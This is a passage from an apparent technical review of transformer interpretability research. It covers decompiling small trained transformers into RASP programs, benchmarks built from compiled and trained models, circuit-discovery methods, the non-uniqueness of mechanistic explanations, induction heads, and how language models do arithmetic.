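The elementwise operation allows an opening bracket if the depth is below 4, a closing bracket if the depth is above 0, and the end of the string if the depth is 0. The operation matched no primitive, and Huang and colleagues read these rules from its inputs and outputs. The program agreed with the network on 99% of strings. It uses the start token in the same way as the compiled C-RASP programs, although nobody built this method into the network.

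### How much of the code is known primitives

Library primitives replaced 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLPs across all the published programs. Most operations therefore have a known type, such as "attend according to this table", but their contents are learned.

The library's small size may partly explain this. In the program for reversing a string, several matrices look like primitives with extra rules for marker tokens, a combination the library lacked. In other cases, the unmatched part contains most of the algorithm. One network had to accept only strings made up of an even number of a's. Its program finds the position of the start token, then passes that position and the current one to an elementwise operation that determines whether the distance between them is even. The program doesn't show how the operation does this.

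RASP permits such a step. Both the copying network and the even-length network count as successful decompilations, but the copying network is much better evidence that trained networks are compositions of *known* primitives.

The last stage of the method can also make a program tidier than the network, because it trains the unmatched matrices further on the task loss instead of the difference from the network's predictions. For brackets nested up to twelve deep, the program's accuracy on the task rose from 92% after pruning to 100% after the final simplifications, and its match accuracy rose from 92% to 99%. Two published programs matched their networks less closely after simplification. The program for counting agreed with its network on only 86% of inputs, and the one for finding the majority in each of three interleaved strings agreed on only 80%, although other networks for the same tasks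 gave programs above 90%.

### Failures of the network or of the method

Huang and colleagues argue that failing to decompile a network that doesn't generalize is a finding about the network, not a defect of the method. They think such networks rely on heuristics for which no short program exists, so a decompiler should find none. They accept that the method could miss an existing program if layer normalization is hard to linearize or the MLPs cannot be split, but they consider this uncommon.

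The argument risks becoming circular. They expect no short program in these networks because of the conjecture that links short programs to generalization, and they then cite the pattern of successes and failures as support for that conjecture. An independent reason to trust the failures would help, but there are three reasons to doubt them.

In Huang and colleagues' results, whether a network counts as decompilable depends almost entirely on whether its layer normalization can be made linear. But normalization can be part of a readable program. Yang and Chiang's compiler uses it to restore a fixed difference between true and false at every input length, so a network that worked like one of their compiled transformers would probably fail this test. Huang and colleagues partly address this problem with a second experiment, which kept the original normalization and pruned connections between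 whole heads and MLPs. Most of the networks that had failed still needed a large share of their connections. This makes a short program less likely but doesn't rule one out, because the experiment never broke the connections down into selectors.

Including long test inputs also favours networks that generalize. Any correct program agrees with a network that is nearly always correct, but a program for a failing network has to reproduce its mistakes on long inputs. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were almost perfect up to 50 tokens and poor beyond 100. When they required agreement only up to 50 tokens, the method decompiled three of the six. The other three had match accuracies near zero after linearization. So some networks that fail on long inputs do run a short program over the range they were trained on, and the strict link between decompilation and generalization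 depends partly on the input lengths tested.

The third doubt comes from the five formal languages on which networks generalized but the method failed. One is the bracket language with a maximum depth of three, although the method decompiled networks for depths two, four and twelve. The depth-three network is the same size as the depth-two network, with one layer, one head and 16 dimensions, and it made no errors on long strings. A short program for the task exists, because changing a 4 to a 3 in the depth-four program produces one. Either the network solves the task in some other way, or it implements such a program and the method failed to find it.

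Another of the five is the language of strings whose last non-2 symbol is 0. C-RASP cannot express it, and transformers had failed on it in the earlier C-RASP experiments, but this network was right on every long test string. Huang and colleagues suspect that their test strings were too easy, since they did not design them to be difficult. If so, the network never learned the general rule, and the failure to decompile it supports their view. Match accuracy may be misleading for the same reason, because they also measured it on random inputs. A program and a network can agree on almost all random strings and still differ on rare ones, as with Lee and colleagues' histogram program, which failed on seven copies of one digit.

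### One task, several programs

Huang and colleagues kept the best-generalizing network for each task, so their main results show what training can produce but not what it usually produces. To address this, they trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, with the same settings but different random starts.

| Task | Generalized | Decompiled | Different graphs | Different programs |
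|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Majority of 0s and 1s | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Sort | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copy, no repeated token | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Reverse, no repeated token | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Copy, no repeated pair | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Count | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The link between generalization and decompilation is strong here but no longer perfect. At least six of the 80 networks are exceptions. Three generalized but were not successfully decompiled, and three were decompiled even though their accuracy on long inputs was below 90%, perhaps only slightly.

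The last two columns show an advantage of programs over circuits. After pruning, the ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter had seven different graphs of connections, because the useful head was in a different place or some redundant connection survived. A researcher comparing circuits would see seven mechanisms, but all ten networks gave the same program. Each line of a D-RASP program also specifies an operation, even if its matrix is hard to read, while circuit discovery identifies only which connections matter.

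For more complex tasks, the programs differed between random starts and between points in a single training run. One network learned to copy strings in which single tokens repeat but no pair of neighbouring tokens does. After 3,300 training steps, its program used two selectors, one matching the current token and one matching the token before it. Adding their scores favours the position where both match, which is how a compiler could implement `and`. By the end of training, an MLP instead combined three successive tokens into one variable, with a dimension for every possible combination, and a single selector compared these combinations. The network copied about equally well at both points, so measuring accuracy would not have revealed the change.

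The choice of pruning settings matters less. In *Decompiling Transformers*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues compared all the runs that reached 90% match accuracy for each of 21 networks. For 17 networks, every run gave a graph that either contained the published one or was contained in it, and for ten, every run gave the published program. They also let readers browse the programs from different runs.

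### What would count against the conclusion

Huang and colleagues describe their results as the most direct evidence so far that transformers often implement interpretable RASP programs. This is a fair description for small networks trained on one task, because the programs come from the weights of ordinary networks, and the program for copying is a composition that theorists had written down in advance. Huang and colleagues do not expect a whole language model to reduce to a short program, though parts of one might.

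The word "often" makes the conclusion hard to refute, and so does treating failures as informative. The conclusion would be easier to test if someone measured how frequently the method misses a program that is there. That measurement requires networks that are known to run a short program but have dense weights and normal layer normalization. If the method recovered nearly all of those programs, the five formal languages would become real counterexamples, as long as the networks trained on them also generalized to difficult inputs. If it missed many, its failures on parity and addition would be little evidence about the networks trained on those tasks.

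If researchers regularly extracted short programs from networks that fail on long inputs, and the programs reproduced those failures, that would count against the proposed link between short programs and generalization. Editing a network's internal values tests an extracted program more strictly than match accuracy does. In the copying network, for example, a researcher could change the record of the previous token at one position from 7 to 5. If the network runs the extracted program, it should then follow a 5 with the token at that position.

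## Using compiled models to check interpretability methods

A tool that explains a network as a program can miss a program the network implements or report one it doesn't. Both errors are hard to catch on an ordinary trained network because nobody knows the right answer. Lindner and colleagues therefore proposed compiled transformers as test cases. A researcher writes a program, compiles it, runs an interpretability tool on the resulting weights, and checks the tool's explanation against the program.

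The usual alternative is to check a tool against a circuit that people found by hand, but these circuits are unreliable. A well-known one in GPT-2 small covers indirect object identification, the task of finishing a sentence like "Ann and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to" with "Ann". In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) disturbed this model's components one at a time. Some components outside the published circuit affected the output more than some inside it. Disturbing the first MLP, which is outside the circuit, changed the answer 99.9% of the time.

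### Circuit discovery on two compiled models

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits. ACDC treats the network as a graph of heads and MLPs joined by edges, and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the signal with another value and measures how much the output changes. If the change is below a threshold, it permanently removes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit.

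The replacement value can be zero or the signal the same edge carries on a different input. Conmy and colleagues tried both on two Tracr models, whose true circuits have 10 and 15 edges, and on three tasks in trained language models, where they had to use circuits found by hand as the reference. The scores combine how many true and false edges ACDC includes across all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1.

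| Task | Model | Signal from another input | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of x | compiled | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Reverse | compiled | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Complete Python documentation | trained | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Choose a later year | trained | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Indirect object identification | trained | 0.87 | 0.54 |

Replacing activations with zeros gave perfect results on the compiled models, but replacing them with activations from another input worked better on all three tasks in trained models. Someone who tuned ACDC only on Tracr models would have chosen the wrong setting for language models. The results probably differ because most activations in a compiled network are already zero, while in a trained network zero may be a value that an activation never takes.

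Replacing signals with those from another input can also fail, because it misses heads that depend only on positions. Such a head carries the same signal on every input of a given length, so the replacement changes nothing and ACDC deletes the edge. Conmy and colleagues had to scramble the position vectors in the second input to find these heads.

ACDC also has trouble with redundancy. Suppose two heads output *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1, and the next layer computes

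$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$$

which is 1 if either head outputs 1. When both do, removing one of them changes nothing, so ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues report that none of the three methods they studied finds both inputs of such a gate.

They also checked for false alarms by shuffling a trained network's weights, which destroys its algorithm. The other two methods could still fit circuits to the shuffled network in some settings, which suggests they are more likely than ACDC to report circuits that don't exist.

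### A larger set of programs

Two compiled models are too few to compare tools reliably, but writing RASP by hand is slow. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, collected 121 programs with the help of a language model. Each had to pass five checks:

1. The RASP code runs without errors.
2. It gives the same outputs as a Python function on 1,000 inputs.
3. It passes Tracr's own validator, which catches some programs that would not compile into an equivalent transformer.
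4. It compiles into weights.
5. The compiled transformer gives the right outputs on the same 1,000 inputs.

A version of GPT-4 wrote 49 of the programs correctly, and Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the rest. They then used 20 programs as examples in a prompt and tested several models on the other 101. With five attempts at each, GPT-4 Turbo wrote valid programs for 57. It succeeded on 96% of the same tasks in Python, so the difficulty was in writing the algorithms in RASP. Its successes were mostly on easy programs, and its score fell to 29% when the researchers weighted each program by its number of RASP operations. The models dated from early 2024, and the researchers expected later ones to do better.

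Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the collection for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them. They argue that a method that works on trained transformers should also work on Tracr models, which would make success on Tracr models a minimum requirement. They also argue that a method that meets this requirement may still fail on trained transformers.

The second half of this argument is clearly right. Compiled networks have one-hot variables, idle layers and no superposition, and so few of their weights are nonzero that a tool could find much of the circuit just by listing the nonzero ones. Lindner and colleagues call their own models "not necessarily realistic", although training could in principle find such weights. Compressing the residual stream creates superposition, but Gupta and colleagues point out that the idle components still output zero.

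A tool that fails on compiled models may still work on trained ones. When ACDC replaced activations with those from another input, it did well on all three tasks in trained models and badly on both compiled models. Its scores on the trained models may be too high because they were measured against circuits found by hand, but the result suggests that a tool can fail on compiled models because their weights are unusual.

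### Training a network to run a known program

Gupta and colleagues wanted networks with known programs but more realistic weights. They trained new transformers, using the compiled ones to supervise both the internal steps and the answers. The new networks have up to four heads per layer, more than most of the programs need. For each head and MLP that a program uses, they chose a component in the same layer of the new network to do the same job, leaving the other components spare.

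Training relies on interchange interventions. An interchange intervention runs a network on one input, called the base, but replaces the output of one component with the value it has on another input, called the source. Strict interchange intervention training repeats three steps:

1. Choose a component of the compiled network and perform the same interchange there and in the matching component of the new network. Penalize the new network if the two outputs differ.
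2. Choose a spare component of the new network and interchange its value. Penalize the network if its output is no longer the correct answer for the base.
3. Run the new network normally and penalize wrong answers.

In the fraction-of-x program, the variable `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1 on the base x a c x and 0, 1, 1, 0 on the source a x x a. Replacing the base's values with the source's changes the program's output from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. An interchange in the MLP that stands for `is_x` must change the new network's output in the same way, while one in a spare head must leave the output unchanged.

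The second step is new. An earlier method used only the other two steps, so spare components could take over part of the computation without any penalty. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, networks trained that way often depended on their spare components. In the strict networks for the 16 main programs, an interchange in any one spare component changed at most 9% of the answers, and usually none. For later networks, the researchers made interchanges in about half of the spare components at once, which discourages backups (components that become active only when another one fails).

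InterpBench contains 86 of these networks. Of these, 85 are based on RASP programs, including 59 programs from TracrBench. The other implements a simplified version of the circuit for indirect object identification that researchers found by hand.

### How realistic the networks are

Gupta and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that their networks resemble ordinarily trained ones. First, they compared the distributions of weight sizes for the fraction-of-x task. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.16 between the strict network and an ordinarily trained one, and 6.87 between the compiled network and the ordinary one. Second, they ran ACDC at many thresholds, disabled the components it rejected, and measured each network's remaining accuracy. Across five tasks, the accuracy of ordinary networks had an average correlation of 0.80 with that of strict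 networks and 0.57 with that of compiled ones.

The weight comparison is weak evidence, because shuffling all the weights of a trained network would destroy its algorithm without changing the distribution of the weights. The ACDC comparison is better evidence, since it depends on how the network works. Neither comparison addresses superposition. Gupta and colleagues say the networks have too few features to show superposition, because each network performs only one task.

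The known circuits are also not perfectly accurate. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all the components outside the known circuit with their average values at once, accuracy fell below 65% in four of the 16 networks. It fell to zero in the fraction-of-x network, but an answer there counted only if it was within 0.05 of the original, and 84% were within 0.25. The researchers suggest that changing so many components at once puts a network into states it never normally reaches. They may be right, but "known program" still slightly overstates what is known about these networks.

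Even so, the benchmark distinguished methods that earlier tests could not. Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC with four faster methods. Two are versions of subnetwork probing, one of which learns which nodes to keep and the other which edges. The other two are versions of edge attribution patching. The simple version estimates the effect of every edge from gradients, and the refined version averages the gradients over several points. ACDC and refined attribution patching performed best, with no significant difference between them. A randomly chosen ACDC score beat a randomly chosen score from simple attribution patching 91% of the time, and one from node-level subnetwork probing 74% of the time. On hand-found circuits, ACDC and subnetwork probing had looked about equally good.

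This ranking may be partly due to how the researchers trained the networks. They trained each one until it was perfect on the validation data, which left very small gradients and probably put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage.

InterpBench's networks have dense weights and known programs, so they could also help measure how often a decompiler misses a network's program. But strict training determines only which component carries out which step, not how that component stores the result. A decompiler's output could therefore differ from the original program and still be correct.

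### Two programs with the same outputs

All these tests assume that researchers can tell whether a network runs a given program. Outputs are not enough for this, as a task from Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, shows. The input has four items, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. The answer is true if both pairs match or neither does, so AABB and ABCD give true and AABC gives false. One program compares each pair first:

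```
left   = (w == x)
right  = (y == z)
answer = (left == right)
```

Another copies the first item and does everything else in one step:

```
first  = w
answer = ((first == x) == (y == z))
```

The two programs agree on every input, so match accuracy cannot distinguish them. An interchange intervention can. Take AABC as the base and DDEF as the source:

| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
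| Variable replaced | `left` | `first` |
| Value on the base | true | A |
| Value on the source | true | D |
| Answer before | false | false |
| Answer after | false | true |

Both inputs start with a matching pair, so replacing `left` changes nothing. Replacing `first` makes the second program compare D with A, so the first pair no longer matches. The second pair doesn't match either, so the answer becomes true. A researcher who suspects that a component holds one of these variables can use this test to find out which.

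The test is harder in practice because the researcher has to decide where in the network to look for each variable. A variable may be spread over many neurons, and the more places the researcher can try, the more likely some program is to fit by accident.

### Many explanations for one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. Many programs can compute this function. One checks that at least one input is true and that not both are, and another checks whether only the first or only the second is true.

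Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits by running every possible subnetwork on its own, and found 85 that computed the function perfectly. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates in about 536 different ways, all consistent with their activations. The researchers then started from two candidate programs and looked for neurons that could hold the programs' variables. Both programs had placements that passed every interchange test, 159 in total.

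The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to use the same neurons for many tasks.

The problem is smaller for transformers that sort or copy than the huge numbers imply. With two true-or-false inputs, there are only four cases to test, apart from some added noise, and only 16 functions that a true-or-false variable could represent, so a wrong program has few chances to fail. Many of the explanations also differ only in which neurons hold a variable, and a network with spare capacity may actually compute the same thing twice. Méloux and colleagues respond that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They still found 3,209 valid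 circuits in the last layers of a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

They also discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. On a pragmatic view, it only has to predict what the network will do and help people control it. That standard is reasonable for many uses, but it gives up the claim that a model runs this program rather than another one. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

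### When the search supplies the program

Researchers train an alignment map to find variables spread over many neurons. The map is an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. Researchers interchange a few of these coordinates, convert the result back into activations, and let the network finish its computation. Interchange accuracy is the share of cases in which the network then gives the answer the program predicts. The standard method allows only linear maps, essentially rotations.

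Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, any program can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as with text.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- Every answer can be produced from some state of each layer.
- The network has enough room for the program's variables in the right order.
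- The network solves the task.

If a layer's activations still identify the whole input, a sufficiently complex map can recover the input, compute any variable the program needs, and select activations that produce the predicted answer. The map then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

The proof shows only that such a map exists, and the map might work only on the inputs used to construct it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps and tested them on new inputs. On the four-item task, their most complex maps reached over 80% interchange accuracy on a network with random weights. For indirect object identification, they used the Pythia language models and a program whose single variable records the order of the names. Their maps reached 100% accuracy even on untrained models that could not do the task.

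Linear maps were more informative. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, they came close to a perfect match only after training, roughly in line with the model's own ability. Restricting the test to linear maps therefore makes it meaningful, but it also assumes that the model stores its variables linearly, and good evidence suggests that some variables are not stored that way. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Even complex maps don't fit every program, however. The match for the program that copies the first item stayed near 50% with every kind of map.

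A sensible precaution is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the map scores just as well there, its success on the trained network is no evidence that the network implements the program.

### Explanations that fail on new inputs

An explanation can also fit a network well on familiar inputs but fail on others. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. They then simplified the second layer's attention head, as researchers often do to make a head readable, and compared the simplified network with the original.

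When they kept only the four most important dimensions of the head's queries and keys, the simplified network made the same predictions as the original almost every time on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. The main dimensions seemed to capture rough features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and to miss finer distinctions that matter for harder strings. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a simple example in which a network could identify an easy feature perfectly with only two dimensions kept, but needed at least four to identify a hard feature better than chance.

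Another simplification put all of a head's attention on the best-scoring position, which is close to what a RASP selector does when only one position matches. The simplified network behaved much like the original except on strings nested more than ten deep, where it was slightly more accurate. A RASP program based on this head would therefore make the original network look more general than it is.

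The problem also appeared in larger models trained to predict Java code. Simplified heads matched the originals less well on other programming languages than on Java. The effect was largest for a head that copies repeated names, apparently an induction head. With that head simplified, the model's predictions of repeated names agreed with the original's 75% of the time on Java but as little as 61% on other languages. Agreement on inputs like the training data is not enough to validate a program, even for a well-understood mechanism like induction.

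### Comparing networks without naming the program

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test for whether two networks run the same program. The test doesn't require anyone to write the program down. It is based on the idea that two programs are equivalent if every network that runs one also runs the other.

The test creates variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task. In each of *n* rounds, it checks for both networks whether a variant's internal activations are more similar to those of another variant of the same network than to those of the other network. If *s* is the number of times this happens, out of a possible 2*n*, the score is

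$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the networks run different programs, a variant should nearly always resemble variants of the same network more than variants of the other, so *s* is close to 2*n* and the score is close to 0. If they run the same program, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so *s* is close to *n* and the score is close to 1.

Sun and Toneva tried this on the task of deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six RASP programs, four that sort the list and check the result and two that look for duplicates by counting. They used Gupta and colleagues' training technique to make 100 networks for each program, with different architectures and weights. Pairs of networks with the same program scored high. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting program averaged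 0.01. The score therefore reflects how closely two programs are related, but it's unclear how high it has to be for them to count as the same.

To help identify programs in ordinary networks, a researcher could compare a trained network with sets of networks that run known programs and see which set it resembles. The test has two weaknesses. To create the variants in each set, researchers must already know which components don't matter, so any mistakes in circuit discovery carry over. The test also measures similarity by how well a linear function can convert one network's activations into the other's, so it might treat two networks that run the same program as different if one stores a variable in a non-linear form.

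## Evidence from pretrained language models

Researchers have extracted programs from small transformers that each learned one task. Pretrained language models learn to predict the next token across a vast range of text, and nobody has a full program to compare them with. Like Weiss and colleagues, Huang and colleagues doubt that one simple program could express a whole language model, because its training text is so varied. They suggest that the model might instead contain short sub-programs for particular tasks, with induction heads as a likely example.

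Their own method is hard to apply at this scale. It handles models that add position vectors to the residual stream, which most current models don't do, and it writes attention as tables over the vocabulary. With a 50,000-token vocabulary, a single token-to-token table would have 2.5 billion entries. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a RASP-like program extracted from a pretrained language model, so the evidence for sub-programs is less direct.

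### Induction heads in language models

Researchers look for heads that behave like the induction program by giving a model the same string of random tokens twice in a row, so that memorized text can't help. In the second copy, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the current one in the first copy. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use strings of 50 tokens and define a head's induction score as the average share of its attention that goes to that token. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small open models, while a random head would score about 0.01.

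These scores describe only attention, so researchers also remove the heads to see how performance changes. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested three models on predicting artificial token sequences from context. Setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance. The 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

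However, attention heads are not the only components that affect copying. In the smallest model in *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the top induction head lowered a score for completing copied sequences by 1.41, but removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. The MLP may add a step that the induction program leaves out, or removing it may disrupt later layers.

Removing a whole head also doesn't show that it uses the record of the previous token, which is what makes induction a composition of two steps. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, tested this by comparing forward and backward copying. Both can use the same record, `prev`, but in different roles:

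```
forward:   match  = select(prev, tokens, ==)
           answer = aggregate(match, tokens)

backward:  same   = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
           answer = aggregate(same, prev)
```

Forward copying searches the records for the current token. Backward copying finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the record stored there. The researchers call heads that copy backward anti-induction heads. Huang and colleagues extracted a program of this kind from a small transformer trained to copy backward.

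Veitsman and colleagues ran each model while blocking every position in the input string from reading the position before it, which erases its record of that position. They saved the resulting keys and values and inserted them into a normal run. Inserting only the keys should break forward copying, and inserting only the values should break backward copying. In both pretrained and fine-tuned models, each change sharply reduced accuracy on the predicted task and left the other task almost intact. In the fine-tuned models, accuracy on the affected task fell to zero.

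This is the test that the induction program calls for, and it gives good evidence that pretrained models compose the two steps. But the case is narrow, because the strings consisted of single letters without repetition and the pretrained models were given ten solved examples before each string.

### What induction heads do not explain

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that induction heads account for much of in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in the prompt without changing its weights. The paper measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Many other researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples of a task.

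Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, a rival explanation of few-shot learning. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They then inserted this average into a prompt with shuffled example answers and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. A head with a large effect seems to carry information about which task to perform.

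Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads did not overlap, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the two scores were correlated, so removing the top induction heads also removed some heads that carry function vectors. They therefore repeated the experiment and spared the top 2% of heads of the other type. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt few-shot accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still hurt it considerably.

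The older measure, the advantage of late tokens over early ones, gave a different result. In models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced that advantage more, although the difference shrank in larger models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division in three other models. Induction is therefore a real sub-program, but it accounts for less of few-shot learning than many researchers had assumed.

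The program that a function-vector head belongs to is less clear. RASP could represent the head's output as a variable that names the task, and a later elementwise operation could apply that task to a word. That one operation would have to contain all the model's stored information about opposites, capital cities or whatever other relation the examples show, so finding the head locates the variable but explains very little of the computation.

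Heads can also change roles during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but they found no heads that changed from function-vector heads to induction heads. They speculate that learning induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn.

### Retrieval and copying, forwards and backwards

Veitsman and colleagues asked whether C-RASP's predictions about length generalization still hold after pretraining. In their retrieval tasks, the model sees a string and a query token and must return the token to the left or right of the query token in the string. If the query token occurs several times, the task specifies the first or last occurrence. For the string c 8 r 5 r 3 r 0 and the query r, the first occurrence has 8 on its left and 5 on its right, and the last has 3 and 0. In the copying tasks,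 the model reproduces a string, with or without repeated tokens, in the original or reverse order.

The researchers proved that direction does not affect whether a C-RASP program with position tests exists. Such a program can retrieve from the first occurrence of a token, because an extra step can mark where each token first appears, but it cannot retrieve from the last occurrence, for the same reason that C-RASP cannot tell which of two letters came last.

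The researchers tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion, each with and without instruction tuning. They prompted each model to do the tasks on strings of 10 to 50 tokens, with 1,500 strings for each length. They then fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on each task separately, with strings of up to 100 tokens, and tested it on strings of 101 to 200.

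| Task | C-RASP program | From a prompt, up to 50 tokens | Fine-tuned, 101 to 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve, query occurs once | yes | fairly good rightwards, worse leftwards | perfect |
| Retrieve at first occurrence | yes | poor, worst leftwards | perfect |
| Retrieve at last occurrence | no | poor, worst leftwards | accuracy drops |
| Copy, no repeated token | yes | near perfect forwards, worse backwards | perfect |
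| Copy, repeated tokens | no | near perfect forwards, worse backwards | accuracy drops |

Before fine-tuning, the theory predicted poorly which tasks the models would do well. They copied strings with repeated tokens almost perfectly, although no program exists for that task, and often failed to retrieve from the first occurrence, even though a program for it exists. In every matched pair of tasks, they also did better on the rightward version than the leftward one. This gap remained when the prompt contained only examples, so words such as "right" and "forward" did not cause it. Veitsman and colleagues attribute the gap to pretraining, which seems to produce stronger induction heads than anti-induction heads.

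The theory concerns inputs longer than those in training, and 50 tokens is short for a language model, so these results don't refute it. Fine-tuning provides a fairer test, since the researchers controlled the training lengths. The theory's predictions were then correct for all ten tasks, and the difference between directions largely disappeared. In the longer retrieval tests, the query occurred only in the first half of the string, so a model could not succeed by looking only at recent tokens. However, the test covered only one pretrained model, and the researchers counted only training runs whose loss reached zero.

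They also looked for signs of the limit in longer prompts. The unmodified models had to copy 1,500 paragraphs of scrambled Latin filler text, each about 500 tokens long. With the same prompts, the models had copied passages from recent research papers perfectly. On the filler text, they made occasional errors. These began almost exclusively after tokens that had several different successors in the paragraph, which is also the induction program's weakness.

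About 32 of the 72 distinct tokens in a typical paragraph were ambiguous in this way. They probably filled a much larger share of the 500 positions, since an ambiguous token has to occur more than once, so the pattern is probably less striking than the count of distinct tokens makes it look. Any method that copies by matching a short stretch of recent text would also tend to fail at these points, so the errors are compatible with induction but don't show that the model uses it.

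### C-RASP against other theories

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* compared C-RASP with six other theories of what transformers can do. It tested five language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning switched off so they had to answer without intermediate steps. A task counted as easy if at least one model scored 90% or more at the largest size, after correction for guessing.

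C-RASP agreed with the results on 12 of 17 tasks, more than any other theory, but 11 of those 12 were correct predictions of failure. The models failed 15 of the 17 tasks, so predicting failure every time would have beaten all seven theories. C-RASP also predicted success on deciding whether at least half of a string's bits are 1. The language models failed this task at 128 bits, while small transformers trained on it handled 256 bits after seeing strings of at most 32. Pretraining therefore doesn't necessarily teach a program that the architecture can learn.

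The same experiments also produced an exception in the other direction, a success on a task that has no C-RASP program. Small transformers learned to return whatever followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol, and some still succeeded at eight times the longest training length. Veitsman and colleagues had found that models failed to generalize on a very similar task. The results may differ because the test strings here had only four symbols, so the latest occurrence was usually a few positions back, whereas Veitsman and colleagues placed it far away.

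With reasoning enabled, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at 128 items. Sub-programs within a single forward pass therefore account for only part of what a language model can do, because writing out steps lets it combine many passes.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Addition has a short program that children learn in school. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) examined how four pretrained models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The models were Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. All the numbers were small enough to be single tokens.

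The researchers replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from another problem and measured the change in the answer. In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLPs in the second half of the network computed the answer there. With everything outside this circuit fixed at its average value, the correct answer kept 96% of its normalized score. The measurement used only problems the model had answered correctly.

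About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for this performance. Each seemed to respond to a simple pattern, such as an even first number or an answer between 150 and 180, and many raised the scores of answers that fit the pattern. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another those from 140 to 160, and a third those that end in 8. Only 158, the correct answer to 226 − 68, gets a higher score from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

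They sorted 91% of the important neurons by type of pattern, then tested each type by removing its neurons. Removing one type lowered accuracy on problems that fit its pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from a baseline of 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems. In Pythia, removing the 25 most relevant neurons per layer for a given problem reduced accuracy almost to zero, even early in training, so the model did not seem to start with another method and replace it later.

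These tests show that the neurons matter where their patterns apply, but they don't rule out a more orderly computation behind them. People chose the types of pattern, and a neuron counted as matching a pattern if the overlap was at least 60%. Nikankin and colleagues point out that models which read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

### Rival accounts of the same arithmetic

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that language models use structured, compositional processes and not merely heuristics. It identifies groups of MLP neurons responsible for particular digits of the answer, across several models and ways of splitting numbers into tokens. It also cites Lindsey and colleagues, who found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has one pathway for the rough size of a sum and another for its last digit. For 226 + 68, a rough range of 290 to 298 and a last digit of 4 leave only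 294.

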